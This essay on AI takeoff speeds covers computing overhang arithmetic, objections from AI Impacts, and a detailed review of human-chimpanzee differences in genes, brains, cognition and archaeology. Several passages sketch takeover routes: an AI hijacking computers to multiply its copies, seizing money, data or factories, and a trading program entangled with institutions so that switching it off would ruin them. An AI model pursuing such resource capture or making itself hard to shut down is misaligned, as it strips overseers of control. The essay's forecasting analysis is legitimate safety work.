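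If hardware limits AI, the first human-level system will appear when the best-funded project can barely afford to run it. That leaves little computing power for more copies, and further growth has to wait for more hardware. If software limits AI, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the right design. Once they find it, they can immediately run many copies, fast copies or a bigger version. Sandberg concluded that the transition would be fairly gradual if it came early and very sharp if it came late, and that it was hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth.

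Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and in some year the best-funded project could afford to run one human-level AI if it had the software. If the software arrives ten years after that, the same budget pays for 32 copies. After twenty years it pays for 1,024, and after thirty for almost 33,000. Sandberg's account of a late arrival also included an intelligence explosion, but the project would have these copies even if none of them improved the design.

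Muehlhauser and Bostrom likewise treated "computing overhang" and recursive self-improvement as two separate reasons to expect a sudden transition. If the algorithms proved very difficult while hardware kept improving, they wrote, copies of the first human-level AI could soon outnumber people. The copies might also think thousands or millions of times faster than people, adding a serial overhang to the parallel one. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, also listed speed and copying as separate advantages of software minds, and thought speed especially important if software is the bottleneck.

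Comparing clock speeds can exaggerate the serial overhang, because one processor cycle does very little. Yudkowsky compared a processor running at 2 billion cycles a second with neurons that fire at most about 100 times a second, a ratio of 20 million. But a language model has to run through all its layers in turn for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. At ten tokens a second, it writes around 450 words a minute, perhaps three times as fast as a person talks. Faster hardware can improve on that, but clock speed gives little idea of how much.

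A long delay in the software also increases the number of copies an AI could run more than it increases their speed. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that the rapid growth in processors' serial speed had ended in 2004, while the number of transistors on a chip kept rising. Capturing computers adds no serial speed unless the new ones are faster. An AI that takes over 10,000 machines can perform 10,000 times as many operations per second, but each machine still runs at the same speed. If future AI depends on long chains of reasoning, much of that parallel power could be hard to use. *hardware hedging*, a discussion of the risks in buying AI hardware, raises the possibility that a breakthrough could make training either much more parallel or highly serial.

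Chess offers a rare chance to measure an overhang in hindsight. Deep Blue, a supercomputer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish reaches the same level on a home computer from 1994. Better algorithms had the same effect as about a hundredfold increase in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress. A developer with Stockfish in 1994 could have run a world-class chess player on a great many home computers.

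Neural-network chess programs cope less well with slow hardware, though, and a machine without enough memory may be unable to run a program at all. *Measuring hardware overhang* points out that old computers don't count towards the overhang if powerful AI needs chips with a lot of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, occupies 500 gigabytes, which is all the memory of about thirty 16-gigabyte home computers. Those computers would also have to pass data back and forth for every token, so counting their operations per second would greatly overstate their value.

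### How many copies could run on a training cluster?

In his hardware-limited case, Sandberg expected the first human-level AI to need nearly all the computing power its makers could afford. That is roughly right for training a large language model, but running one takes far less. devrandom (2024) estimated in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that if developers reach human-level AI with a method like today's, the hardware that trained it could run millions of copies at once.

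A rough calculation gives a similar number. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, and the model uses 10¹² parameters for each token it produces.

- A hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster performs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
- Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP. At ten tokens a second, one copy needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.
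- Dividing the cluster's rate by the copy's rate gives about 2.9 million copies.

The size of the model matters less than one might think. Training on a fixed body of text takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If D is the number of training tokens, T the length of training in seconds and r the speed of each copy in tokens per second, the number of parameters cancels:

copies = 3D / (T × r)

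In the example, D is about 83 trillion. A model ten times as large, trained on the same text in the same time, would need a cluster ten times as large, and that cluster could run the same number of copies of the larger model. The overhang is large because training processes trillions of tokens in a few months, while one copy produces only a few tokens each second. The formula is less accurate if much of the training consists of practice on tasks, because the model then has to produce text as well as learn from it.

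The calculation assumes that the whole cluster is free once training ends, and that its chips do as much useful work when running the model as when training it. Chips usually do less when running a model, because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. At a quarter of the training efficiency the cluster could run about 720,000 copies, and at a tenth about 290,000. Processing long documents reduces the number further, since each copy must hold its own intermediate results for the text in memory.

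The arithmetic also doesn't show that a copy can do a person's job, since it would give the same number of copies for a model that writes nonsense. If each copy did as much in an hour as a person does, 2.9 million of them working round the clock would do as much as about 12 million people on a 40-hour week.

Whether this route avoids recursive self-improvement depends on what the copies do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If those copies design better AI systems, which then design better ones again, the process is recursive self-improvement. Using the copies to trade shares or break into computers would give an advantage without that loop.

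### Would the computers already be full?

The best objection to the copying argument comes from AI Impacts. Nearly every product takes much more effort to develop than to reproduce, especially software. If easy copying were enough to cause discontinuities, they would be common. They are rare because a slightly worse product usually came first, and there were many copies of that too. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was nearly as good, so people see little reason to switch quickly.

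The reply to the example is that the developer's previous model was already running in large numbers. Suppose each copy of the old model does 90 per cent of a person's work and each copy of the new one does all of it. Replacing a million copies raises total output from that of 900,000 workers to that of a million, a gain of 11 per cent, which is the same percentage gain as replacing one copy. Running more copies increases the absolute gain but not the percentage gain, because it multiplies the old and new output by the same number.

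AI Impacts therefore concluded that copying can amplify a discontinuity but can hardly create one. It said the same of the gap between the computing power needed to train a system and the power needed to run it. More generally, it argued that if extra hardware brings outsized gains cheaply, developers should be using an enormous amount of it long before they reach human-level AI.

Some people who worried about AI used the same reasoning to argue for advancing quickly, so that the smartest AIs would always fill most of the available hardware and no single breakthrough could release thousands of powerful copies. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this suicidal, because nobody is close to knowing how to align such AIs. That objection does not address whether keeping the hardware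 full would prevent such a release.

The reply is convincing where each model is a modest improvement on the last. It fails, or partly fails, in some other circumstances.

If the old model does 1 per cent of a person's work and the new one does all of it, replacing a million copies of the old model with the new one multiplies total output by a hundred. AI Impacts accepted that human-level software arriving at the time it was writing would have been far better than anything then running and might have spread fast, but pointed out that such software would already have been a discontinuity. This is correct, yet the fast spread still matters a good deal to anyone who expects a crucial optimisation, because a design jump that could have stayed in one laboratory for years may reach millions of machines within days if the machines are already there.

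A modest technical gain can also have a large practical effect. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 37 per cent of jobs. At 99.9 per cent, it finishes about 90 per cent. For a job of 1,000 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from almost zero to 37 per cent. The old copies may therefore have been nearly worthless for long jobs even though they looked almost as good on short ones. But developers can anticipate such a threshold, and human workers can correct some of the mistakes in the meantime, so economic value may rise less sharply than the success rate.

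The reply deals least well with theft. A new audio player spreads gradually because users choose when to replace their old one, but an AI that hijacks computers can spread without anyone choosing it. AI Impacts showed why copying need not cause a jump in the world's AI, but that doesn't rule out a jump in one system's share of it.

Even so, the share of resources a project already holds limits how much it can gain by capturing more. A project with 10 per cent of the world's computing power can gain at most a factor of ten by taking the rest, which would cut a language model's error by only 11 per cent on the exponent of 0.05. Gaining a factor of 10,000 requires starting with no more than a ten-thousandth of the total. Readers of Bostrom's book reached much the same conclusion in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the reading group. One suggested that a human-level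 AI could earn or steal resources its makers never had, but thought this would apply to nine men in a basement and not to a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

The pure form is therefore strongest for a small project that matches much richer rivals while using a tiny fraction of their hardware. Such a project must already have a remarkably efficient design. Capturing resources would then multiply an advantage that came from a crucial optimisation, so the project would be combining the two routes.

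### Money, data and factories

Money can buy the other resources, and an AI can earn it without any new insight into AI. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* puts the human effort to improve intelligence at 30,000 people. One human-level AI joining them would hardly change the rate of progress. The article argues that the AI would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on hardware every year. *Why AI may not foom* describes a similar loop, in which four times the hardware makes an AI four times as smart, and it then earns four times the money.

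These loops are not recursive self-improvement, because they buy hardware without changing the AI's design. Their speed is limited by the return on that hardware. Suppose the computers for one copy cost $50,000 and the copy earns $100,000 a year after running costs. Each copy can then buy two more every year, so the number of copies triples annually. Even if wages and hardware prices never change, a 10,000-fold increase takes more than eight years. For a hard takeoff, the AI would need a lump sum from investors, a run of trading profits or theft, and then someone with enough computers to sell or rent to it.

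An AI could also use money as a defence. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* imagined a share-trading program with investments arranged so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions. This program would need only great skill at one important activity and the ability to outwit the people trying to stop it, not general intelligence.

Data seem well worth capturing because an AI can read much faster than a person. *Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's account, in which an AI of roughly human ability might read the whole internet and quickly become much better. A commenter asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Developers do train language models on enormous amounts of public text, so this is a strong objection for anything published. It applies less to private records and the results of experiments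 that nobody else has run. Taking those might give one system knowledge that its rivals lack, although copying data leaves the owner with the original. Yudkowsky raised another possibility, that people make poor use of the experimental data they already have, in which case an AI could gain by using those data better, without capturing anything.

Factories are the slowest of these resources to turn into an advantage. An AI that gained control of a chip plant would still have to wait weeks or months for the next chips, and a new plant would take years to build. To gain an advantage sooner, the AI would have to take over existing computers.

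## What separates humans from chimpanzees in genes, brains and behaviour

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, estimate that the human and chimpanzee lines split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The differences between the two species arose after that, on one line or the other. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky used several claims about these differences to support his suggestion that a few last changes to a mind's design can matter enormously. He wrote that the two species share 95 per cent of their DNA, that their brains have not diverged much in gross anatomy, that the human prefrontal cortex (the front part of the brain's outer layer) is six times as large as that of a standard primate our size, and that human artefacts suddenly became more sophisticated a few tens of thousands of years ago. Biologists and archaeologists have since produced much better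 evidence on all four claims, and it supports some of them better than others.

### One per cent, five per cent or more than ten

A human or chimpanzee genome is about three billion letters long, written in a four-letter alphabet. Researchers compare two genomes by lining up the stretches that match and counting the differences, and the result depends heavily on what they count.

The famous figure of a 1 per cent genetic difference came from early comparisons of protein-coding sequences, according to *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*. Those sequences are a small part of the genome. In 2005 the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium published the first draft of a whole chimpanzee genome. It found 35 million single-letter differences from the human genome, or 1.23 per cent of the letters it could align. Some of these letters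 also vary among people or among chimpanzees, and excluding them leaves a difference of roughly 1 per cent, as *What makes us human* explains.

The consortium also found about 5 million insertions and deletions, places where one species has letters that the other lacks. These are far fewer than the single-letter changes, but each can be long, and together they cover about 90 million letters, or roughly 3 per cent of the genome. Adding the single-letter changes brings the total difference to a little over 4 per cent. In 2002 the geneticist Roy Britten did the same kind of count on a much smaller sample of DNA and found a difference of about 5 per cent, which agrees with Yudkowsky's "95 per cent".

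Both counts left out the most repetitive parts of the genome, which the technology of the time could not read. Yoo and colleagues read them almost completely in six ape species, including chimpanzees and bonobos. They found that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome either fails to align with another ape's or has no simple one-to-one match. The range covers comparisons among several apes, so its upper end is not an estimate for humans and chimpanzees.

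| What researchers count | Size of the difference |
|---|---|
| Single-letter differences, leaving out those that vary within a species | about 1% |
| All single-letter differences in DNA that aligns | 1.23% |
| Single-letter differences plus insertions and deletions | 4–5% |
| All DNA without a simple one-to-one match | 12.5–27.3%, depending on the apes |

Much of the DNA in the last row consists of short repeated sequences, and the number of repeats changes quickly in evolution. One class, satellite DNA, makes up 4.9 per cent of the Bornean orangutan's genome and 13.0 per cent of the gorilla's. If one species has a thousand copies of a sequence in a row and another has 1,400, the extra 400 have no match, even though they contain no new sequence. Repetitive DNA is also hard for software to align, and Yoo and colleagues attribute part of the gap to that. All four rows can therefore be right.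 They differ mostly because of the method used, so neither the first nor the last row alone can show whether people are nearly chimpanzees.

### Why the percentage says little about function

Counting the letters that differ gives an insertion of 10,000 repeated letters 10,000 times the weight of a single changed letter, even though the insertion may do nothing and the changed letter may alter a protein. In the 2005 data, insertions and deletions made up one in eight of the separate changes but about 72 per cent of the letters that differed.

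Most of the single-letter changes probably do nothing either. Mutations with no effect accumulate at a fairly steady rate in every species, and six million years is enough time for millions of them. Proteins changed only a little. The 2005 consortium found that 29 per cent of the proteins it compared were identical in the two species and that a typical protein differed by two amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. This is one reason many geneticists look for the important differences in the DNA that regulates genes, as Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson proposed in 1975. A regulatory change can alter when, where and in what quantity cells make a protein without changing the protein itself.

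The best-studied candidates are human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that hardly changed over most of vertebrate or mammalian evolution and then changed unusually fast on the human line. About 3,000 have been identified, averaging some 260 letters each, and 96 per cent lie outside protein-coding sequences, according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*. Together they contain about 780,000 letters, or 0.025 per cent of the genome, and only some of those letters differ from the chimpanzee's. Many of the regions act as enhancers, which increase a gene's activity. According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, the regions cluster near genes involved in building the neocortex, the large, layered outer part of the brain that matters most for reasoning and language.

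So the changes that affected the mind could be a tiny fraction even of the 1 per cent, and still be very numerous. If only one in ten thousand of the 35 million differing letters had any effect on the brain, that would still be 3,500 changes. The percentage is compatible with a dozen crucial changes or with several thousand modest ones. To find out which, researchers have to alter the DNA and see what happens.

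### Experiments on single genetic changes

ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have, arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene and probably did little at first. Heide and Huttner (2020), in *Genetically modified non-human primate fetuses as models*, explain that a change of one letter, from C to G, later gave it a new function by creating a new site where the cell cuts the gene's message. The cell now removes 55 more letters than before, so it reads the rest of the message in different groups of three. This produces a string of 47 amino acids found in no other protein in nature, and the gene's effect on the brain depends on it.

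Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex in the fetal marmoset*, put the gene ARHGAP11B into marmosets, small monkeys whose neocortex is normally smooth. They included the gene's own human control sequence, so that it was active in the right cells and at about the level found in human fetuses. Progress Educational Trust's *human gene triggers bigger brain in monkeys* reports that the gene was active in the neocortex of five of the seven transgenic fetuses. In those five, the neocortex was larger and had begun to fold. It had more neurons in its upper layers and more basal radial glia, a type of stem cell that is plentiful in the human fetal brain.

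The team removed the fetuses by caesarean section on day 101 of a 150-day pregnancy, before any were born. Heide and Huttner said they did this for ethical reasons, because they could not predict how the animals would behave and because extra neurons are not always good for a brain. Some human disorders with an enlarged or overfolded cortex, for example, cause seizures. The experiment shows that the gene can enlarge a primate's neocortex, but nobody knows whether it would have made a marmoset cleverer.

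A line of mice with human-like amounts of the gene kept a larger neocortex into adulthood and, according to *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, had increased cognitive abilities. The improvement was modest, far short of a new kind of intelligence, and was mainly in how flexibly the mice used their memory. They were also less anxious, which can by itself change performance on a memory test.

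NOTCH2NL is a family of human genes that also arose by partial copying, probably three to four million years ago. *Human-Specific NOTCH2NL Genes Affect Notch Signaling and Cortical Neurogenesis* (Fiddes, Lodewijk and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments on organoids, which are pea-sized pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells and have no behaviour to test. Human organoids without the genes matured too early and stayed smaller. In mouse organoids with one of the genes added, stem cells kept dividing for longer before turning into neurons. People who lack the stretch of chromosome around the genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones, but that stretch contains other genes too.

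The evidence on TKTL1 is more contested. Nearly all living people have one amino acid in this protein that differs from the one in apes and Neanderthals. In *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals* (2022), Pinson, Xing and colleagues found that the modern version increased the number of basal radial glia in mouse embryos and the older version did not. Ferret embryos with the modern version also produced more neurons. Herai and colleagues objected in 2023 that a small number of people alive today carry the older version without any obvious ill effect. Pinson's group replied that they had known this, that their experiments concerned the developing brain, and that whether the change matters for the adult brain was a separate question. The objection seriously weakens the case that TKTL1 explains why modern people think differently from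 Neanderthals, but it doesn't challenge the effect on stem cells. Neither group tested the behaviour of an animal with the modern version.

HARE5 is an enhancer and one of the human accelerated regions. It raises the activity of FZD8, a gene for a receptor that receives the signal for brain stem cells to keep dividing. Duke Today (2015) reported that, in an early experiment, mice in which the human enhancer controlled this gene had brains 12 per cent larger in area than mice with the chimpanzee enhancer. But the added DNA could have landed anywhere in the mouse genome, and its position affects how active a gene is. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* points out that the experiment did not control for this.

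Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025), in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, avoided the problem by replacing the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version in its normal place, and found a smaller effect. In the published reviews of the paper's first version, one referee put the growth of the cortex at 2–3 per cent and another at about 6 per cent. The Debrief later gave 6.5 per cent. The first version also reported a rise of about 22 per cent in the share of mature neurons in newborn mice. When the researchers recounted by density at a referee's request, they found that the newborn result was no longer significant and removed it, but three-week-old mice still had significantly more neurons.

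The same group found that the human enhancer differs from the chimpanzee's by four DNA letters, each of which makes it stronger. In human organoids with the chimpanzee letters, fewer stem cells were dividing. In living mice with the human enhancer, activity in different regions of the cortex was less correlated, which Liu and colleagues describe as greater independence between regions. After a referee asked whether the cortex might have lost connections instead, the researchers counted synapses, the contacts between neurons. They found no change in the total but conceded that each neuron could have fewer. They did not test the animals' intelligence in this work, and ZME Science reported that it was not yet clear whether the mice were smarter. SciTechDaily quoted Debra Silver, who led the research, as calling the changes "subtle".

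Mice that lack the enhancer HAR123, another accelerated region, are worse at adapting when the rules of a task change. This is evidence that the enhancer matters for flexible behaviour in mice, but removing the mouse version doesn't show what the human version added.

None of these changes comes close to explaining the whole difference in brain size. The human neocortex is about three times as large as the chimpanzee's, according to Technology Networks' *human specific gene causes a larger neocortex in monkeys*. If each change enlarged the neocortex by 6 per cent and the effects multiplied, tripling its size would take 19 changes. At 2.5 per cent each, it would take about 45. Effects in mice may not carry over to apes, so these figures are not estimates of the actual number. Still, the genetic changes found so far look more like many modest contributions than a single decisive one. Researchers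 have mostly looked for genes that affect the number of neurons, however, and a change in how neurons connect or learn could have a large effect on the mind yet barely show up in these experiments.

### A large primate brain

An adult human brain has a volume of roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres, and a chimpanzee's is a little under 400. For a long time nobody had a reliable count of the neurons in either. Brain cells are packed unevenly, which makes them hard to count. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel solved this by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that came from neurons and counting a small sample under the microscope.

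Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used this method in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (2009) and counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, with about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and most of the rest in the cerebellum, at the back of the head. The evidence for chimpanzees is thinner. Extrapolation from other primates suggests about 28 billion neurons in the whole brain. In *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* (2016), Collins and colleagues estimated 3.7 billion for half of one animal's cortex, which would make about 7.4 billion for both halves. On these figures, a person has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee in the whole brain and a little over twice as many in the cortex.

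Herculano-Houzel's main finding was that brains scale differently in rodents and primates. In rodents, larger brains have larger and more thinly spread neurons, so a brain with ten times the neurons weighs about 35 times as much. In primates, neurons stay about the same size on average, and a brain with ten times the neurons weighs only about eleven times as much. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of around 35 kilograms. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass.

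By this measure, humans have an ordinary primate brain that is very big. Its size relative to the body is unusual, but Herculano-Houzel has argued that the great apes are the exceptions, with bodies that are large for their brains. The finding is strong evidence against the idea that humans got their abilities from a special kind of neural tissue with many more cells per gram. It is weaker evidence about brain design in general, because the method dissolves the brain before counting its cells, which destroys the wiring. Brains with the same number of cells per gram could be wired quite differently, just as two computers can be with the same number of transistors per gram.

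The growth was also slow. *Australopithecus*, an early relative that walked upright, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. The brain of *Homo erectus* was about twice that size by a million years ago, and people with brains of modern size lived in Morocco around 300,000 years ago. Yudkowsky's figure of a fivefold increase over five million years is too high, since the fossils suggest about a threefold increase. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel and colleagues, 2024) found that brains grew mainly by gradual change within species, with little sign of sudden enlargement when new species appeared.

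### Is the prefrontal cortex six times too large?

Yudkowsky's figure of six for the prefrontal cortex may come from multiplying two factors. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our weight, and in the 1990s the anthropologist Terrence Deacon argued that the prefrontal cortex takes up about twice the expected share of that brain. Only the second factor is disputed.

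Semendeferi and colleagues (2002), in *Humans and great apes share a large frontal cortex*, found from brain scans that frontal cortex made up about 38 per cent of the cortex in humans and about 35 per cent in chimpanzees. But the frontal lobe includes areas that control movement, and these could hide a larger difference in the prefrontal part. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, measured the prefrontal part separately. Its share of the cortex's grey matter, where the neurons' cell bodies lie, was up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques and 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. For the white matter underneath, which consists of connecting fibres, the ratios were 2.4 and 1.7.

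The calculation gives 3 × 1.9, or 5.7, if the "standard primate" is built like a macaque, which makes Yudkowsky about right, but 3 × 1.2, or 3.6, if it is built like a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee comparison is the relevant one for an argument about what happened after humans and chimpanzees split, because the apes' ancestors had already gone through part of the expansion by then. The larger difference in white matter may matter more than either figure, since it suggests that the prefrontal cortex became better connected as well as bigger.

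The difference is smaller still when measured in neurons. Gabi and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution*, found that about 8 per cent of cortical neurons are prefrontal in humans and in the other primates they examined. If chimpanzees have the same share, the human prefrontal cortex has a little over twice as many neurons as the chimpanzee's, the same ratio as for the whole cortex. However, the study counted only the cortex in front of a particular landmark as prefrontal, and in humans much of what other anatomists call prefrontal lies behind it. The true ratio could be somewhat higher, but these measurements give no reason to think it is near six.

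### Apes and children on the same tests

Brains provide only indirect evidence of ability. In one of the largest direct comparisons, *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, judging quantities, using a tool and working out what had caused a noise. The social tasks involved learning a solution by watching somebody, following another's gaze, communicating where a reward was and understanding what a person was trying to do.

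On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. The chimpanzees did much better than the children at using a stick to rake in a reward. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right and both ape species about a third. Herrmann and colleagues took this as support for the view that humans first differ from apes in skills for learning from other people, rather than in having higher general intelligence on every kind of task. If a larger brain made people better at everything, the children should have led on both sets of tasks.

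Critics objected that the comparison favoured the children. In a 2008 letter to *Science*, Frans de Waal and three colleagues pointed out that the children were tested by their own species, often with a parent close by, while the apes had to read the intentions of another species, usually through a barrier. This would lower the apes' scores on the very tasks where they did badly. Upbringing matters too. A 2011 study by Russell and colleagues found that apes raised in close contact with people did better on the communication tasks than apes kept in ordinary captivity. The gap of about 40 percentage points therefore probably overstates what evolution changed. But the children's advantages are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the apes understood the setting well enough to match them on the physical tasks.

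Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to macaques and baboons. The monkeys did about as well as chimpanzees on most of the tasks, despite having much smaller brains. Either an ape's larger brain adds less ability than people assume, or the tasks are too coarse to detect what it adds. If the tasks are too coarse, a tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is weak evidence that the two have equal ability.

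The tie on physical tasks also doesn't last. *Differences in the early cognitive development of children and great apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014) compared children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, they performed alike on physical tasks and the children did better on social ones. By four, the children were ahead on both, and the apes' physical scores hadn't changed. Children may build their later lead by learning from others, or human brains may take longer to mature. The study cannot separate these explanations, because children's brains mature while the people around them talk, teach and answer questions. An adult who can do algebra differs from a chimpanzee far more than a toddler does, but no test of adults can remove the effects of their society.

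### A revolution that may not have happened

In Europe, Neanderthal layers give way about 45,000 years ago to layers with finely made blades, bone tools, ornaments and, soon afterwards, cave paintings and carved figures. The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that a genetic change around 50,000 years ago had given people a fully modern mind. This would fit the idea of a last gear well, because people with modern-looking skeletons had existed long before then.

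Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this account in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They reviewed the African record and found that the supposed novelties had appeared there tens of thousands of years earlier. Blades, bone points, fishing, long-distance transport of materials and the use of pigment appeared at different places and times, not all together. They attributed the abrupt change in Europe to the arrival of immigrants, who brought what people in Africa had developed over more than 200,000 years.

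Later finds have mostly supported them. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, Brooks and colleagues (2018) described obsidian tools about 300,000 years old whose stone came from 25 to 50 kilometres away, along with worked lumps of pigment. Shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco are more than 140,000 years old. Engraved pieces of ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa are over 70,000 years old. At Kalambo Falls in Zambia, Barham and colleagues (2023) found two logs notched to fit together about 476,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens* is known to have existed.

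Genetics poses a separate problem for the idea that a late mutation made language, art and complex technology possible. Schlebusch and colleagues (2017) estimated from ancient southern African genomes that the deepest split among living human populations began between 350,000 and 260,000 years ago. All these populations have language, art and complex technology. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had the necessary abilities. A useful mutation could have spread between populations later through interbreeding, but it would have had to reach all of them.

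The archaeological record is still uneven. *The revolution that still isn't* (Scerri and Will, 2023) stresses that beads and engravings appear at some African sites, vanish for thousands of years and appear again elsewhere. Figurative painting is late on present evidence. The oldest known example, a scene of people and a pig in a cave on Sulawesi, Indonesia, is at least 51,200 years old. Archaeologists recover only what survives, and older sites are rarer, so an apparent burst of art and ornaments may reflect better preservation. Growing populations could also produce a real burst without any change to the brain.

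Human brain anatomy may also have changed late. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, compared the insides of fossil skulls. The oldest members of our species already had brains of modern size, but they were longer and lower than ours, and the rounded modern shape appeared only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The change was gradual and began well before the cave paintings, and nobody knows whether it affected how people thought.

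Over longer periods, technological change clearly did speed up. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, counted the steps needed to make stone tools. For most of the record, toolmakers used no more than about seven. After roughly 600,000 years ago the number rose, eventually to as many as eighteen. Chimpanzees in Ivory Coast, by comparison, were cracking nuts with stones 4,300 years ago in much the same way as they do now. The human acceleration was large, but it took hundreds of thousands of years and began long before the period in which Yudkowsky placed his sudden revolution.

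## What the human-chimpanzee gap implies for AI

The known biological differences between people and chimpanzees are modest, but the difference in power is enormous. People have landed on the Moon, and whether chimpanzees survive depends largely on what people decide. The argument from this contrast to AI has four steps:

1. The biological change between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and ourselves was small.
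2. The gain in power was huge.
3. So the space of possible minds contains steep places, where a small change in design brings a large gain in ability.
4. So AI development may meet a steep place too.

Yudkowsky has used the comparison since 2008, including in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares.

Step 3 follows only if the biological change made individual minds much more able and that ability caused the gain in power. Step 4 assumes that developers will come late and suddenly to a steep stretch, where small changes produce large gains in ability, instead of working their way up it from the start. Even if both steps hold, they don't establish a hard takeoff, which starts at roughly human level, where the climb from chimpanzees ends. An advocate therefore needs either another steep stretch above human level or an AI that climbs the same one with advantages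 that early humans lacked.

Yudkowsky described an AI of the latter kind in a written exchange with Christiano in 2021. Suppose chimpanzees have most of the parts of general intelligence, and adding some capacity for reflection gives a human. Early humans could not make their brains a hundred times larger, but the owners of a working AI could give it a hundred times as many chips, and some of its thoughts might run 10,000 times as fast as ours. In this scenario, a crucial optimisation comes first and a hardware overhang multiplies its effect.

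### Was the biological change small?

The mathematics of natural selection limits how much redesign could have happened since the split, and it is a better guide than the percentage of DNA that differs. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used two standard results. A new gene that gives its bearers a reproductive advantage of s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, the time it takes is roughly

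generations = 2 ln(N) / s

where N is the size of the population. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations to do so. If a second gene is useful only alongside the first, it has to wait until the first is common. Six million years contain about 240,000 generations of 25 years, which is enough for roughly 270 such changes in strict succession, though many more can spread side by side.

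Yudkowsky used this limit to explain why human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains rather than new organs. Even if selection on brains became far stronger, there was too little time to build deep new machinery. The premise therefore holds by evolution's standards. Engineers might see it differently, since 270 successive improvements could occupy a research field for years, and natural selection would have kept each one only if it already helped. The limit is compatible with both long, steady progress and a sudden advance.

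*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the timelines of evolution and AI research. If the relevant evolution began 500 million years ago and AI research began in 1955, the roughly seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and people correspond to about one year of AI research. The essay calls this comparison very forced, and it is, because there is no reason for AI research to spend the same fraction of its history on each stage as evolution did.

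### The argument from brain size

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper also uses human evolution against the objection that linear gains in ability need exponentially more computing power. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's.
2. The two brains share nearly all their architecture, so the changes in "software" were modest.
3. If ability grew only with the logarithm of computing power, these changes would have brought a small gain.
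4. The gain was large, so the returns were not logarithmic.

If ability grows with the logarithm of brain size, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount of ability, and a threefold increase adds a little under half as much. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and humans. A logarithmic law would make the two gains in ability equal, but only the gain from chimpanzees to humans led to mathematics and spaceships.

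This is a good argument against the view that power depends only on brain size and grows logarithmically with it. But Yudkowsky thought we could learn very little from brain size, because most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees were almost certainly in the algorithms. If a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn *Australopithecus* into a human, he reasoned, evolution would have done it much sooner, since organ size can change quickly under strong selection. The only firm conclusion he drew was that going from *Australopithecus* to modern humans did not take a hundredfold larger brain as well as better algorithms.

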